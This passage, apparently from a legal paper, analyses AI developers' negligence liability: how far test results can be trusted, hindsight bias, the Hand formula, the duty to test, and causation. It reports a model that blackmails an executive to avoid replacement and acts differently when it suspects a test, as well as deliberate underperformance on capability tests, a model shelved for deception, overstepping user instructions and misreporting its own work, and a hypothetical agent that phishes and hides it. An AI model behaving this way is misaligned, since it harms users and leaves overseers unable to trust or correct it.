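| Negative, 40% detection | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |

A positive result on the stronger test makes it six times as likely that the model has the ability, but there is still a 39% chance that the result is a false alarm. A developer could reasonably respond by running a different kind of test, but would find it much harder to justify releasing the model without further testing or extra safeguards.

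A negative result lowers the estimated risk by about two thirds if the elicitation was good, but by only about a third if it was weak. The system card might describe both results in the same words. A jury deciding how far the developer was entitled to rely on the result therefore needs to know how thoroughly the testers tried to elicit the capability.

The chance that a model has the ability despite a negative result also depends on how many comparable models have it. If half do, that chance is 24% after a negative result on the stronger test. A developer that keeps using the same test while models improve therefore gets less reassurance from a negative result every year. In practice, nobody can calculate these figures with much confidence, because that would require testing a large set of models whose true abilities were already known.

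Some reassuring findings rest on very little testing. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that there was very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that conclusion and did not think the company's report adequately supported it. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the finding depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. A jury might not consider that survey much of a test, even if it believed all 16.

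### Why tests miss abilities

A score depends on the testers as well as the model. OpenAI cautions that its results are a lower bound. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that this caution applies to every developer, because outsiders may have better tools, more computing power or different hunches. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, cites METR's finding that on certain tasks for AI agents, changing the elicitation method made a much larger difference than changing the model version.

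Repeated attempts can raise an attacker's chance of success. At GPT-5.5's success rate of two in ten on the simulated network intrusion, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has a 67% chance of getting in at least once. The right probability for a jury to consider therefore depends on how many attempts a real attacker would get.

Refusals can also hide a model's ability. Anthropic found that refusals lowered some biology test scores for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, so it took several scores from an earlier version without the usual safeguards. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed, though Anthropic believes the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

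Models can also recognise tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues had several models classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as coming from either evaluations or real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human baseline scored 0.92.

A model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 played an office assistant that could blackmail an executive to try to avoid being replaced. The researchers told it to consider whether the situation was real. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. The study measured the model's willingness to blackmail rather than its capability. Because the researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached,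 other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap.

A model that deliberately did badly on capability tests would be a bigger problem for the courts. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that no test of the unchanged model can detect certain concealed abilities. In the worked example, the detection rate for such an ability might fall to 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. After a negative result, the chance that the model has the ability would then still be 10%. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was not good enough at deception to invalidate the company's evidence.

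These limits weaken a negative result as a defence, mainly because developers know about them. A company that describes its scores as a lower bound in its system card cannot easily tell a jury that it took a low score as proof of safety. It would have a stronger defence if it showed how much effort it put into elicitation and why it thought an attacker was unlikely to elicit more capability.

### Inconclusive results

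In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, although it had not determined that the model needed them. The safeguards were meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 had clearly outperformed an earlier model on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested before. The company "could not rule out the need" for the stricter level, though it could do so for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model.

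Anthropic explained that, under its policy, a model gets the stricter safeguards if it has reached the threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that it is far enough below. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the new Claude model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

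In the uplift trial, the threshold for the stricter safeguards was an uplift of 2.8 times, or a score of 70% when the control group scores 25%. The group using Opus 4 scored 63%, with a margin of 13 percentage points either way, so the threshold was within the margin. The group using Sonnet 4 scored 42%, with a margin of 11 points, which was clearly below the threshold. On this measure at least, it was reasonable for Anthropic to treat the Opus 4 result as inconclusive and the Sonnet 4 result as negative.

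An inconclusive result should worry a developer more if safe models rarely produce one. If models with the ability are twice as likely as other models to give an inconclusive result, the chance that the model in the worked example has the ability rises from 10% to about 18%. An inconclusive result therefore does not justify assuming that the risk is the same as before the test.

Sixteen months of further work did not resolve the uncertainty. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had passed the thresholds on both of its long virology tasks, but the company still reported significant uncertainty about the risk from Opus 4 and its more advanced successors. In September, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model crosses the threshold, and it continued to treat its most capable models as if they did. In June, it had also found that ruling out a higher threshold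 was a much less clear judgement than before.

Once the safeguards are in place, Anthropic has less reason to settle whether a model has crossed the capability threshold, and it acknowledges that it may spend less time discussing the question. It took a similar approach to sabotage risk, writing its February 2026 report so that the argument would not rest on difficult and subjective assessments of what Opus 4.6 could do. This is sensible safety management, but it means that a plaintiff may never find a clear positive result in the company's files.

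The plaintiff may not need one. "We could not rule it out" is good evidence that the company knew of a risk, though poor evidence that it knew the model had the ability. The developer could cite the same decision as evidence of care, as with OpenAI's announcements about Astra. The dispute would then be about whether the precautions were good enough, and the contractors' unfiltered access would probably get more attention than the virology scores.

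### When nobody ran the test

If a developer never runs the test, the chance that the model has the ability stays at 10% in the worked example. An untested model is then about three times as likely to have the ability as one that passed the stronger test. If earlier or competing models had already shown the ability, the starting chance would be higher.

A developer can skip a test without being careless if it assumes the model is dangerous and applies safeguards to match. Anthropic did not repeat the uplift trial on Opus 4.6, for example. It reserves those expensive trials for models below the frontier, where it has to decide whether weaker safeguards are enough, and it applies stricter safeguards to any model roughly as capable as Opus 4 or more capable. A developer that skips the same test and assumes its model is safe is in a far weaker position, because it has neither evidence of safety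 nor protection if it is wrong.

### Judging the developer as of the release date

Negligence depends on whether a choice was reasonable given the information that the person had or could reasonably have obtained at the time. If courts treated later discoveries as earlier knowledge, a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still be found negligent. That would amount to strict liability (liability without fault). It would also do little for safety, since nobody can respond to a test result that does not exist yet.

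Jurors find it hard to judge a decision without being influenced by its outcome. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski had people consider whether a city should pay for extra precautions against a flood. Three quarters of those deciding in advance thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precautions. Most of those who considered similar evidence after a flood found the city negligent for not taking them. A procedure meant to reduce this hindsight bias had no significant effect.

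Lawsuits also give courts a skewed sample of test results. In the worked example, the stronger test clears 885 models, of which 855 lack the ability to write the worm and 30 have it. Every negative result that reaches a court in a worm case will therefore come from those 30, and the test will look useless to a jury. The developer's expert would have to explain that, before the release, a negative result meant a 3.4% chance that the model had the ability.

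Records from before the release are the best protection against hindsight bias. If the developer fixed its threshold before testing, neither side can change it afterwards. If somebody wrote down how likely they thought the model was to have the ability, the jury has an estimate made without knowledge of the injury. Such a record can also hurt the developer if it shows that staff thought the test was too weak to rely on.

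A company that runs a model on its own servers can tighten the filters or withdraw the model after release, so a jury can consider what the company knew at release and on each later day that it kept the model available. Someone injured through Opus 4 in March 2026 could rely on the *Risk Report* that Anthropic had published the month before. In the contractors' case, much would depend on when Anthropic learned that the filters were off. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, gives up most of this control. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* therefore argues for elicitation testing before such a release, and for continued monitoring where the developer still has control.

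### Which evaluations should count

Since tests vary so much in quality, some scholars want courts to decide which ones deserve weight. (Whether a judge should let an expert testify about a test at all is a separate question of evidence law.) Rane proposes that courts presume AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour. A developer could rebut this presumption with results from tests, preferably independent ones, that cover a representative sample of real uses and have data and code that others can check. Courts would also consider whether the developer left out unpleasant examples. The proposal is partly meant to give companies a reason to test and publish.

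OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards include tests of how their models could go wrong, so Rane is mistaken in writing that such companies publish none. The criteria are still useful for working out how much a system card proves.

Independence matters most when a result is reassuring, because that is the result the company wants. A report by a company's own staff that its model is dangerous goes against the company's interests, so it needs less outside support. Rane's criteria fit this fairly well, since they apply to a developer trying to rebut a presumption and would not stop a plaintiff from relying on an internal memo. But independent testers also need access. METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy of the report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, and found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. Someone with only the public version could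 not have checked what the redactions removed.

Requiring representative test cases works well for accidents in ordinary use. Rane's example is an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk, apparently because the system did not understand jaywalking. A fair sample of real streets would have included jaywalkers. An average score might still have hidden the problem, and in an earlier paper Rane argued for examining the types of mistakes a system makes as well as how many.

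A representative sample of ordinary use is close to useless for assessing deliberate misuse. If one conversation in a million comes from an attacker, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. The sample should represent what attackers would do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) uses a better criterion, rating companies on whether their elicitation matches the effort that likely attackers could make. One framework scored 75% because it linked elicitation to attackers' effort but gave few details about their resources. A court could apply the same criterion to the dairy's case by comparing the testers' tools and time with those of a competent criminal gang.

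Checkable data may be the most useful of Rane's criteria, because it lets the other side check whether the test was any good. At a minimum, an expert needs to know the prompts, tools, number of attempts and model version. *Frontier Lag* treats a capability claim without these details as a claim about one test set-up. With full publication, attackers could learn from dangerous test questions and future models could train on the answers. Rane accepts confidential access for trusted third parties instead.

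Rane would also require a new review when a company wants to use a model for a purpose it wasn't tested for. The example is a tool whose makers developed it to help with bail decisions and later sold it for use in sentencing. The rule is sensible for a single-purpose tool but difficult to apply to a general-purpose model, because customers keep finding new uses for it. A more workable version might require a review when the developer gives the model significant new abilities, such as running code on other people's computers.

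Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose relying more on the AI system itself. After an injury, a court would examine how the system pursued goals and predicted consequences, and what safety features it had, and would treat these as proxies for human intent, foresight and care. This could help a plaintiff when the defendant had run no tests. It also risks hindsight bias, because an examiner who knows how the attack worked can draw out abilities that a careful tester might have missed before the release. And a system's ability to predict a consequence does not show that its developer could have predicted it. The examination would be fairer as evidence about the safety features, if the examiner has the version that was running when the worm got out.

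## Which tests reasonable care requires, and what to do with the results

The dairy and the developer might agree on what the tests showed and still disagree about what the developer should have done. The developer could have tested more, added safeguards, sold the model to fewer customers or kept it off the market. To find a breach, the jury has to think a reasonable developer would have taken some precaution that this one did not.

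### Weighing a precaution against the harm

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known way of deciding which precautions reasonable care requires in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand compared the burden of keeping someone aboard (B) with the probability that the barge would break loose (P) multiplied by the loss if it did (L). A defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution for which B is less than P × L. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more useful to compare a precaution's burden with the expected harm it prevents.

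Jurors rarely see the formula. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the same situation. The formula still helps show which facts the lawyers should argue about.

The burden of a precaution includes the benefits lost by taking it. A filter that blocks questions about hacking also hinders security staff trying to fix their own networks. Ramakrishnan thinks it may sometimes be best for society if a developer releases a model with strong hacking abilities, because defenders could gain more than attackers. Whether they would is an open empirical question, and each side in a lawsuit would call its own expert on it.

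An example in Ramakrishnan's article shows how demanding the formula becomes when the possible harm is enormous. A catastrophe would cost $200 billion and has a 2% chance of happening if the developer takes no precautions, so the expected harm is $4 billion. The developer can cut the risk to 1% with a basic safety regime for $10 million, to 0.5% with an advanced one for $50 million, or to 0.1% with a comprehensive one for $200 million.

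The basic regime prevents $2 billion of expected harm for $10 million. Moving to the advanced regime costs another $40 million and prevents another $1 billion. Moving from there to the comprehensive regime costs another $150 million and prevents another $800 million. Each step prevents more expected harm than it costs, so the Hand formula requires the comprehensive regime.

In a real case, experts would dispute each of these percentages. But with $200 billion at stake, the conclusion can hold even if the estimates are far off. The last step would still be worth taking if it cut the risk by only 0.1 percentage points, a quarter of what the example assumes.

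### When the developer cannot pay for the harm

The choice that costs a developer least can be very different from the one it ought to make. The developer in the example can lose at most its $5 billion in assets, even though the catastrophe would cost 40 times as much. The table shows what each choice would cost the developer under strict liability, where it is liable for the harm however careful it was.

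| Safety regime | Cost | Risk left | Expected harm to everyone | Developer's expected liability | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

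Under strict liability, a developer that cares only about money chooses the basic regime, at a total cost of $60 million.

Under negligence, the developer pays no damages if it meets the standard of care. If courts set the standard at the advanced regime, meeting it costs $50 million. That is less than the $60 million total for the basic regime, so the developer chooses the advanced one. If courts set the standard at the comprehensive regime, meeting it costs $200 million, and the developer does better to adopt the basic regime, accept that it will be negligent, and go bankrupt if the catastrophe happens.

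Ramakrishnan uses the example to argue that negligence gives developers a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes. The figures support this only for the advanced regime. With no precautions, the developer's expected liability is $100 million, so the threat of compensatory damages cannot make the $200 million comprehensive regime worth buying. If a court follows the Hand formula and requires the comprehensive regime, it gets no more safety from this developer than strict liability would. The court would get more safety by requiring only the advanced regime.

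The argument also depends on how predictable juries are. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that the incentive is stronger if the developer can expect a court's view of reasonable care to reflect each reduction in risk. Suppose the developer would certainly lose a lawsuit with the basic regime but might win with the advanced one. It would choose the advanced regime only if it put its chance of losing with that regime below 40%, which would take a lot of confidence in a jury that had just heard about a $200 billion disaster.

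In this example, a developer with more than $30 billion in assets would adopt the comprehensive regime if the negligence standard clearly required it. With more than $37.5 billion, it would also do so under strict liability. The case for negligence over strict liability therefore depends on developers with assets between these two amounts, which are neither very small nor very large relative to the harm.

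The case is stronger for precautions that limit the size of a catastrophe without changing its probability. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no financial reason to choose the safer way, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, the safer choice might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care.

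These calculations leave out a company's concern for its reputation and its staff's wish to avoid causing a disaster. Ramakrishnan also argues that the liability rule can affect who has influence within a company, which may matter more in practice. Under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that following best practices for testing and safeguards offers some protection from ruin. The lawyer can't make that argument under strict liability, so businesspeople and programmers may have more influence over decisions.

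### The duty to test

A test prevents harm only if the developer would act on the result, and we can use this to estimate how much a reasonable developer would spend on the test. In the earlier example, the model has a 10% chance of being able to write the worm. If it can, suppose that releasing it would cause $100 million of expected harm, all of which could be prevented by safeguards costing $20 million (both dollar figures are invented).

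Without a test, the expected harm is $10 million, so the Hand formula does not require the safeguards. The stronger test detects 70% of the models with the ability. After a positive result on this test, the chance that the model has the ability is 61%. The expected harm is then $61 million, and the formula clearly requires the safeguards. After a negative result, the expected harm is $3.4 million, and the formula does not require them.

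If a developer runs the stronger test and acts on the result, safeguards and remaining harm average $5.3 million across all possible results, compared with $10 million if it never tests. The test is therefore worth up to $4.7 million. With weak elicitation, which cuts the detection rate to 40%, it is worth only $2.3 million. By this reasoning, a developer that saved $100,000 by cutting back on elicitation was careless, while one that declined to buy a $10 million test was not. The inconclusive result is harder to act on because it raised the chance to 18%, which puts the expected harm at $18 million, just short of the cost of the safeguards.

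Courts arrived at the duty to test through less arithmetical reasoning. Clarence Borel installed insulation containing asbestos for more than 30 years and died of cancer. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp.* (1973), a federal appeals court applying Texas law held the manufacturers to the knowledge and skill of experts. They had to keep up with scientific research on their products and test those products as thoroughly as the danger warranted. *Borel* is a failure-to-warn case, but its account of what a manufacturer should know applies equally to negligence.

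If courts hold AI developers to the same standard, a developer will have a weak defense if it says its own tests didn't reveal a danger described in a rival's system card or a government institute's report. A developer would also have to adjust its testing to the danger. Ramakrishnan expects more caution with a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own than with one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and still less with one that can find flaws only in simple code.

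Developers that match their testing effort to the danger should still test for harms short of catastrophe. Most published evaluation work by developers concerns cybersecurity, biological weapons and models acting autonomously, as Ramakrishnan notes, though they have more recently committed to significant testing for risks to children and to users' mental health. A chatbot with millions of users will reach many people in distress, so it would be hard to argue that a company selling one took reasonable care if it tested only for bioweapons risks.

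How a developer plans to release its model also affects which tests it should run. If it publishes the weights, anyone with modest technical skill can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. How often the model refuses harmful requests is then a poor measure of the risk, and the developer needs to know what the model can do without those refusals. Ramakrishnan warns that the best ways to bring out a model's abilities may become clear only after release. This is a reason to allow for abilities the tests have missed, and perhaps to delay the release.

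American courts disagree about whether failure to test is a separate basis for liability. In *Kociemba v. G.D. Searle & Co.* (1989), a contraceptive device case, a federal trial court in Minnesota treated negligent testing as one. In *Valentine v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* (1999), a breast implant case, a California appeals court rejected that approach. It was unwilling to hold a manufacturer liable for not running long-term tests when nobody knew what they would have found. On that view, poor testing can help prove that a company designed its product badly or should have given a warning, but a plaintiff cannot win on poor testing alone.

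The California view seems better for AI. A developer can always run one more evaluation, so a plaintiff with a free-standing claim could always name one that the developer had not run. The dairy does not need such a claim, because it can argue that releasing the model without the missing test was careless. It will still have to show that the test would have made a difference.

### What other developers do

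Developers will often say in their defence that they tested as much as anyone else. Hand rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast without working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings, and the barges sank in a storm. Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time. Hand found their owner at fault anyway, because a radio cost little and a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

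*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force. Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The case supports a weaker conclusion, that a court may require more care than companies usually take. It does not require the court to adopt any particular document as the measure of reasonable care. A plaintiff would still need an expert to explain why a reasonable developer would have followed NIST's advice.

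Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that following the advice would not prove much either. They want NIST to strengthen the framework so that companies have to record how they handle new dangers and weigh risks against each other. They cite research that found serious safety problems persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance. An AI developer could similarly run every test on a standard list while ensuring that senior staff never had to discuss an uncomfortable result.

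Testing itself is now a fairly clear custom. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that several companies had started to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities and that best practices were "emerging". By 2026, all the leading developers were publishing the results of such evaluations. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, expects leading firms' practices to become a benchmark for the rest of the industry.

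That benchmark could be hard on small companies, and Ball worries that rules written for today's most advanced models will soon cover firms that cannot afford to comply. Negligence law can partly adjust for this, since a weaker model usually poses less danger and so requires less testing. But it does not lower the standard for defendants who are short of money, so a start-up that releases a dangerous model is unlikely to be excused because it could not afford to test it properly.

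There is much less agreement about what to do after a bad result. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its model work in August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on. A plaintiff suing either company could therefore prove a custom of testing far more easily than a custom of stopping. Practice was similarly mixed in *The T.J. Hooper*, where some tugs had radios and others did not, and Hand decided the case on the cost of a radio and the danger of going without one.

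Following industry custom is not a complete defence. If it were, the leading developers could lower the legal standard by all becoming careless together. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices could spread, because they weaken its competitors' reasons to be careful.

### Breaking one's own rules

The dairy's lawyers will probably compare the developer's conduct with its own safety framework before anyone else's. Courts generally let juries treat a company's internal rules as evidence of what reasonable care required, as with the Ralphs manager's instruction to his drivers in *Cabral*. But they do not usually treat a violation as proof of negligence, because that would leave a company that set itself a stricter rule than the law demands worse off than one with no rule.

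How much a violation proves depends on the purpose of the rule. Publishing the system card a week later than the developer's framework required would have almost no bearing on the worm. If the developer released the model before its safety committee had seen the results of the hacking tests, the violation would be powerful evidence, because the committee's review exists to catch dangers of this kind. A written reason for the violation would help the developer, provided it was recorded before the accident.

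Some scholars would give a company's own standards more weight. William Powers proposed allowing the jury to infer negligence when a manufacturer violates its own specifications, or even requiring the jury to presume it unless the manufacturer proves that it took care. Powers was writing about manufacturing defects, such as a cracked bottle. Ramakrishnan likes the idea but does not think it applies directly to AI, because a model's bad behaviour usually comes from a flaw in the whole product line.

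Ramakrishnan's own proposal could have a similar effect, since it would let a case go to the jury on the basis of a clear malfunction. One version would define a malfunction as behaviour that goes against the developer's specific intentions for the model. If the developer had written that its model should never enter a computer system without permission, doing so would count as a malfunction. Developers might respond by writing down fewer intentions. The proposal partly deals with this by also counting intentions that a developer would be negligent not to have.

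Following the framework does not guarantee reasonable care, since the developer chose the thresholds. OpenAI's framework, for example, covers only mass-scale harm. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of helping someone cause a $50 million shutdown at a hospital, and a $100,000 filter would prevent it. The framework does not cover a harm of that size, but the expected harm of $500,000 exceeds the cost of the filter, so reasonable care under the Hand formula requires the filter.

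A developer can also rewrite its framework, and a plaintiff will want to know when and why it did. The developer has a decent explanation for relaxing a threshold if better research has shown the danger to be smaller, but it will have trouble justifying a change made in the week before a release, when it already had a failing score on file.

### Responding to a bad result

A bad result calls for some response, but does not always oblige a developer to cancel a release. The Hand formula favours the least burdensome response that deals with most of the danger.

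Delay is often the least burdensome precaution. Waiting a few weeks is a small burden compared with the harm from a serious attack, but it reduces the risk only if the developer uses the time to test further or build protections. When OpenAI paused some of its work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, it also expanded its safety testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

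Safeguards cost more, and they do not always work. Besides training the model to refuse and monitoring its use, a developer that keeps the model on its own servers can require proof of a user's age or profession for some functions and watch for customers trying to retrain the safeguards away, as Ramakrishnan notes. The UK AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, although the best-protected ones took longer and more sophisticated attacks to beat. The developer therefore has to show that its safeguards were good enough for a model this dangerous, not that they were unbeatable.

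Limited release gives a model first to the people who can do the most good with it. OpenAI used a version of this in 2019, when it published the smallest version of a language model and held back the larger ones because of concerns about misuse. In 2026, Anthropic gave a model with powerful hacking abilities to certain parties, including organisations that look after critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI likewise gave businesses access first, so they could deal with their vulnerabilities.

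The dairy might still complain that it was not on the list. A small firm is less likely than a bank to get early access, and it may have nobody to install the fixes.

The most drastic response is not to release the model. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

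Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the scope of its authority and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

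These tests measured how the model tends to behave, rather than the most it can do. OpenAI had released the earlier GPT-6 Astra despite its Critical rating for hacking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company significantly strengthened protections before that release. The two decisions can be reconciled because a developer can put a dangerous ability that most customers never need behind filters and identity checks. A tendency to exceed instructions is much harder to contain, since it could show up in any customer's ordinary work.

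The burden of keeping GPT-6.1 Astra off the market was also smaller than it might seem, because customers still had GPT-6 Astra and lost only the improvement between the two versions. A developer that defends a risky release by listing everything its model can do overstates the burden of waiting if an earlier model can do most of it. This argument would be weaker for a company releasing its first model.

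The decision could be used against OpenAI if it later released a model that did just as badly on the same two evaluations. An injured customer would ask why the results stopped one release but not the other. Other developers could face a milder version of this question, since they can no longer say that no serious company would abandon a finished model weeks before launch. But one company's caution does not establish an industry custom, and a jury would need to know whether the other developer's model had done as badly on comparable tests.

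Cancelling a release does not remove the danger if staff keep using the model. Ramakrishnan describes how developers use their most powerful models internally, mainly to speed up AI research. Jain said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe "whether that's in the company, or when we ship it to users". After the Hugging Face break-in, a jury would expect an AI company to know that a model can harm outsiders before it is released.

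### Whether release itself can be negligent

A developer might run every sensible test and add every sensible safeguard, yet a serious risk could remain. Gabriel Weil argues that a developer cannot be held liable for negligence in this situation. As Ramakrishnan reports the argument, courts ask whether a defendant should have taken some further precaution while carrying out an activity, not whether it should have carried out the activity at all. If an AI system does something that current science can neither predict nor prevent, a court cannot identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Weil concludes that courts need strict liability to make developers pay for such harms.

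The argument builds on a standard distinction in the economics of law between how carefully people do something and how much of it they do. A truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier exposes more pedestrians to danger for very little benefit, but hardly any judge would let a jury find the driver negligent for choosing that route. Strict liability would make the driver pay for any accident on the way, which would give the driver a reason to weigh the view against the added risk.

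Ramakrishnan rejects the argument, partly because the distinction is hard to draw. Releasing a model with a large remaining risk could count as too much releasing, but it is at least as natural to call it careless development and release.

Precedent also favours Ramakrishnan. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a weight-loss drug, Pennsylvania's highest court described a manufacturer's duty as a continuum that runs from giving a warning, to giving a stronger one, to withdrawing the product or never selling it. A company breaches the duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In the English case of *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all.

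Both cases have limits as precedents for AI. The cricket club won because balls so rarely left the cricket ground that the risk was not substantial. The claim in *Lance* required the drug to be too harmful for *anyone*, and very few AI models will meet that description, since a model that can write a worm may also help thousands of people with their tax returns. The dairy would do better to argue that the developer should not have released this version to everyone at this time, which would still allow a limited or later release.

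Ramakrishnan also doubts that juries would pay attention to Weil's distinction, which California's jury instruction on negligence does not mention. Society accepts the risks of ordinary driving, including unnecessary trips, but it does not similarly excuse releasing a dangerous AI system on the ground that nobody could have predicted its behavior. A developer that told a jury it had released the model knowing it could not control the danger would invite punitive damages.

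In the lawsuits over dangerous model behaviour that Ramakrishnan found, no developer had tried that defence, and all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. This is some evidence that defence lawyers agree it would sound bad, though the lawsuits are few and recent, and a company facing a more unusual accident might be more tempted to try it.

The Hand formula can cover a decision to release a model. In the example with three safety regimes, the comprehensive regime still leaves $200 million of expected harm. If the model would bring society only $150 million in benefits after the cost of the safeguards, releasing it is careless, however good those safeguards are. But the benefits of a general-purpose model are hard to estimate, and most of them go to people who are not parties to the case. Ramakrishnan accepts that judges sometimes dismiss claims of this kind because they doubt their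 own competence or defer to other branches of government. The *Restatement (Third)* allows a judge to consider competing social concerns and rule that a company owes no duty when the only complaint is that it made the product at all.

Negligence can therefore apply to the decision to release a model, contrary to Weil's claim, though Weil is right to expect that it will sometimes fail to. It is weakest for choices more like the driver's detour, such as how many experimental models a company trains or how many copies it uses for its own research. Each extra model or copy may add a little risk for a little benefit, and it is hard to imagine a jury finding a developer negligent for running one extra experiment.

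## Proving that better testing would have prevented the injury

A developer can test its model carelessly and still owe the victim nothing, because the plaintiff has to connect the injury to the careless part of the developer's conduct. This is harder than connecting it to the model. Scholars call this requirement "tortious-aspect causation", according to Ramakrishnan. A driver who speeds and hits a pedestrian has caused an injury, but the speeding caused it only if the driver would have avoided the pedestrian at the legal speed.

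If the developer was careless in not running a test, the plaintiff has to prove that the test would have revealed the danger, that the developer would then have acted on it, and that this would have prevented the injury.

### A chatbot released after one week of testing

Suppose a developer plans four weeks of safety testing for a chatbot but cuts it to one to meet a launch date. A user later asks whether she can take a cold remedy on top of her usual painkillers, and the chatbot tells her to go ahead. Both medicines contain paracetamol, and the combined dose damages her liver. A jury thinks cutting the testing was careless.

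Her lawyers first have to show that the three cancelled weeks of testing would have exposed the problem. Suppose the chatbot gives advice like this in one of every 500 conversations about combining medicines. Testers who ran 1,000 such conversations would have had an 86% chance of seeing it at least once. With 200 conversations the chance is only 33%, and the claim fails. The chance reaches 50% at about 350 conversations, so a great deal may depend on what was in the abandoned test plan. If the cancelled weeks were meant only for hacking tests, cancelling them did not cause her injury.

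The testers would also have had to notice that the advice was dangerous. A pharmacist would probably have spotted it, but a programmer might not have.

Unlike most plaintiffs, the user can have an expert run the cancelled test now on the same model, but only if the developer has kept the version she used. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that updates, retraining and version changes can make it hard to identify which system caused an injury.

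Proof also depends on what the developer would have done with a bad result. The best evidence is how it handled earlier ones. If it had delayed two previous releases to fix bad medical advice, a jury can infer that it would have done so again. A developer could testify that it would have released the chatbot anyway, but it would be telling the jury that it ignores known dangers. The user's lawyers could reply that a careless decision to release the chatbot should not excuse careless testing.

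Finally, the fix would have to have worked. A three-week delay with no changes would only have postponed the bad advice. Retraining might have corrected the model's answers to the testers' questions but not its answer to hers, which she worded differently. If the fix had been a warning, she might have ignored it.

If each of the three steps has a 75% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all three are true is about 42%, so she has not shown that careful testing would more likely than not have saved her liver. Few jurors would do this calculation unprompted, but the developer's expert might present it to them.

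### Whether opaque models make the proof too hard

Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, observes that scholars of AI liability have mostly avoided causation because it is so difficult to decide whether AI caused a given accident. Gabriel Weil does address it, and treats the difficulty as a reason to replace negligence with strict liability. Nobody can trace the route from a missing test, through a model's inner workings, to a harmful answer, so Weil expects many plaintiffs to fail even when the developer was plainly careless.

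Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this well enough that a careful user would not notice. The victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have stopped this, and Weil thinks such proof may be impossible.

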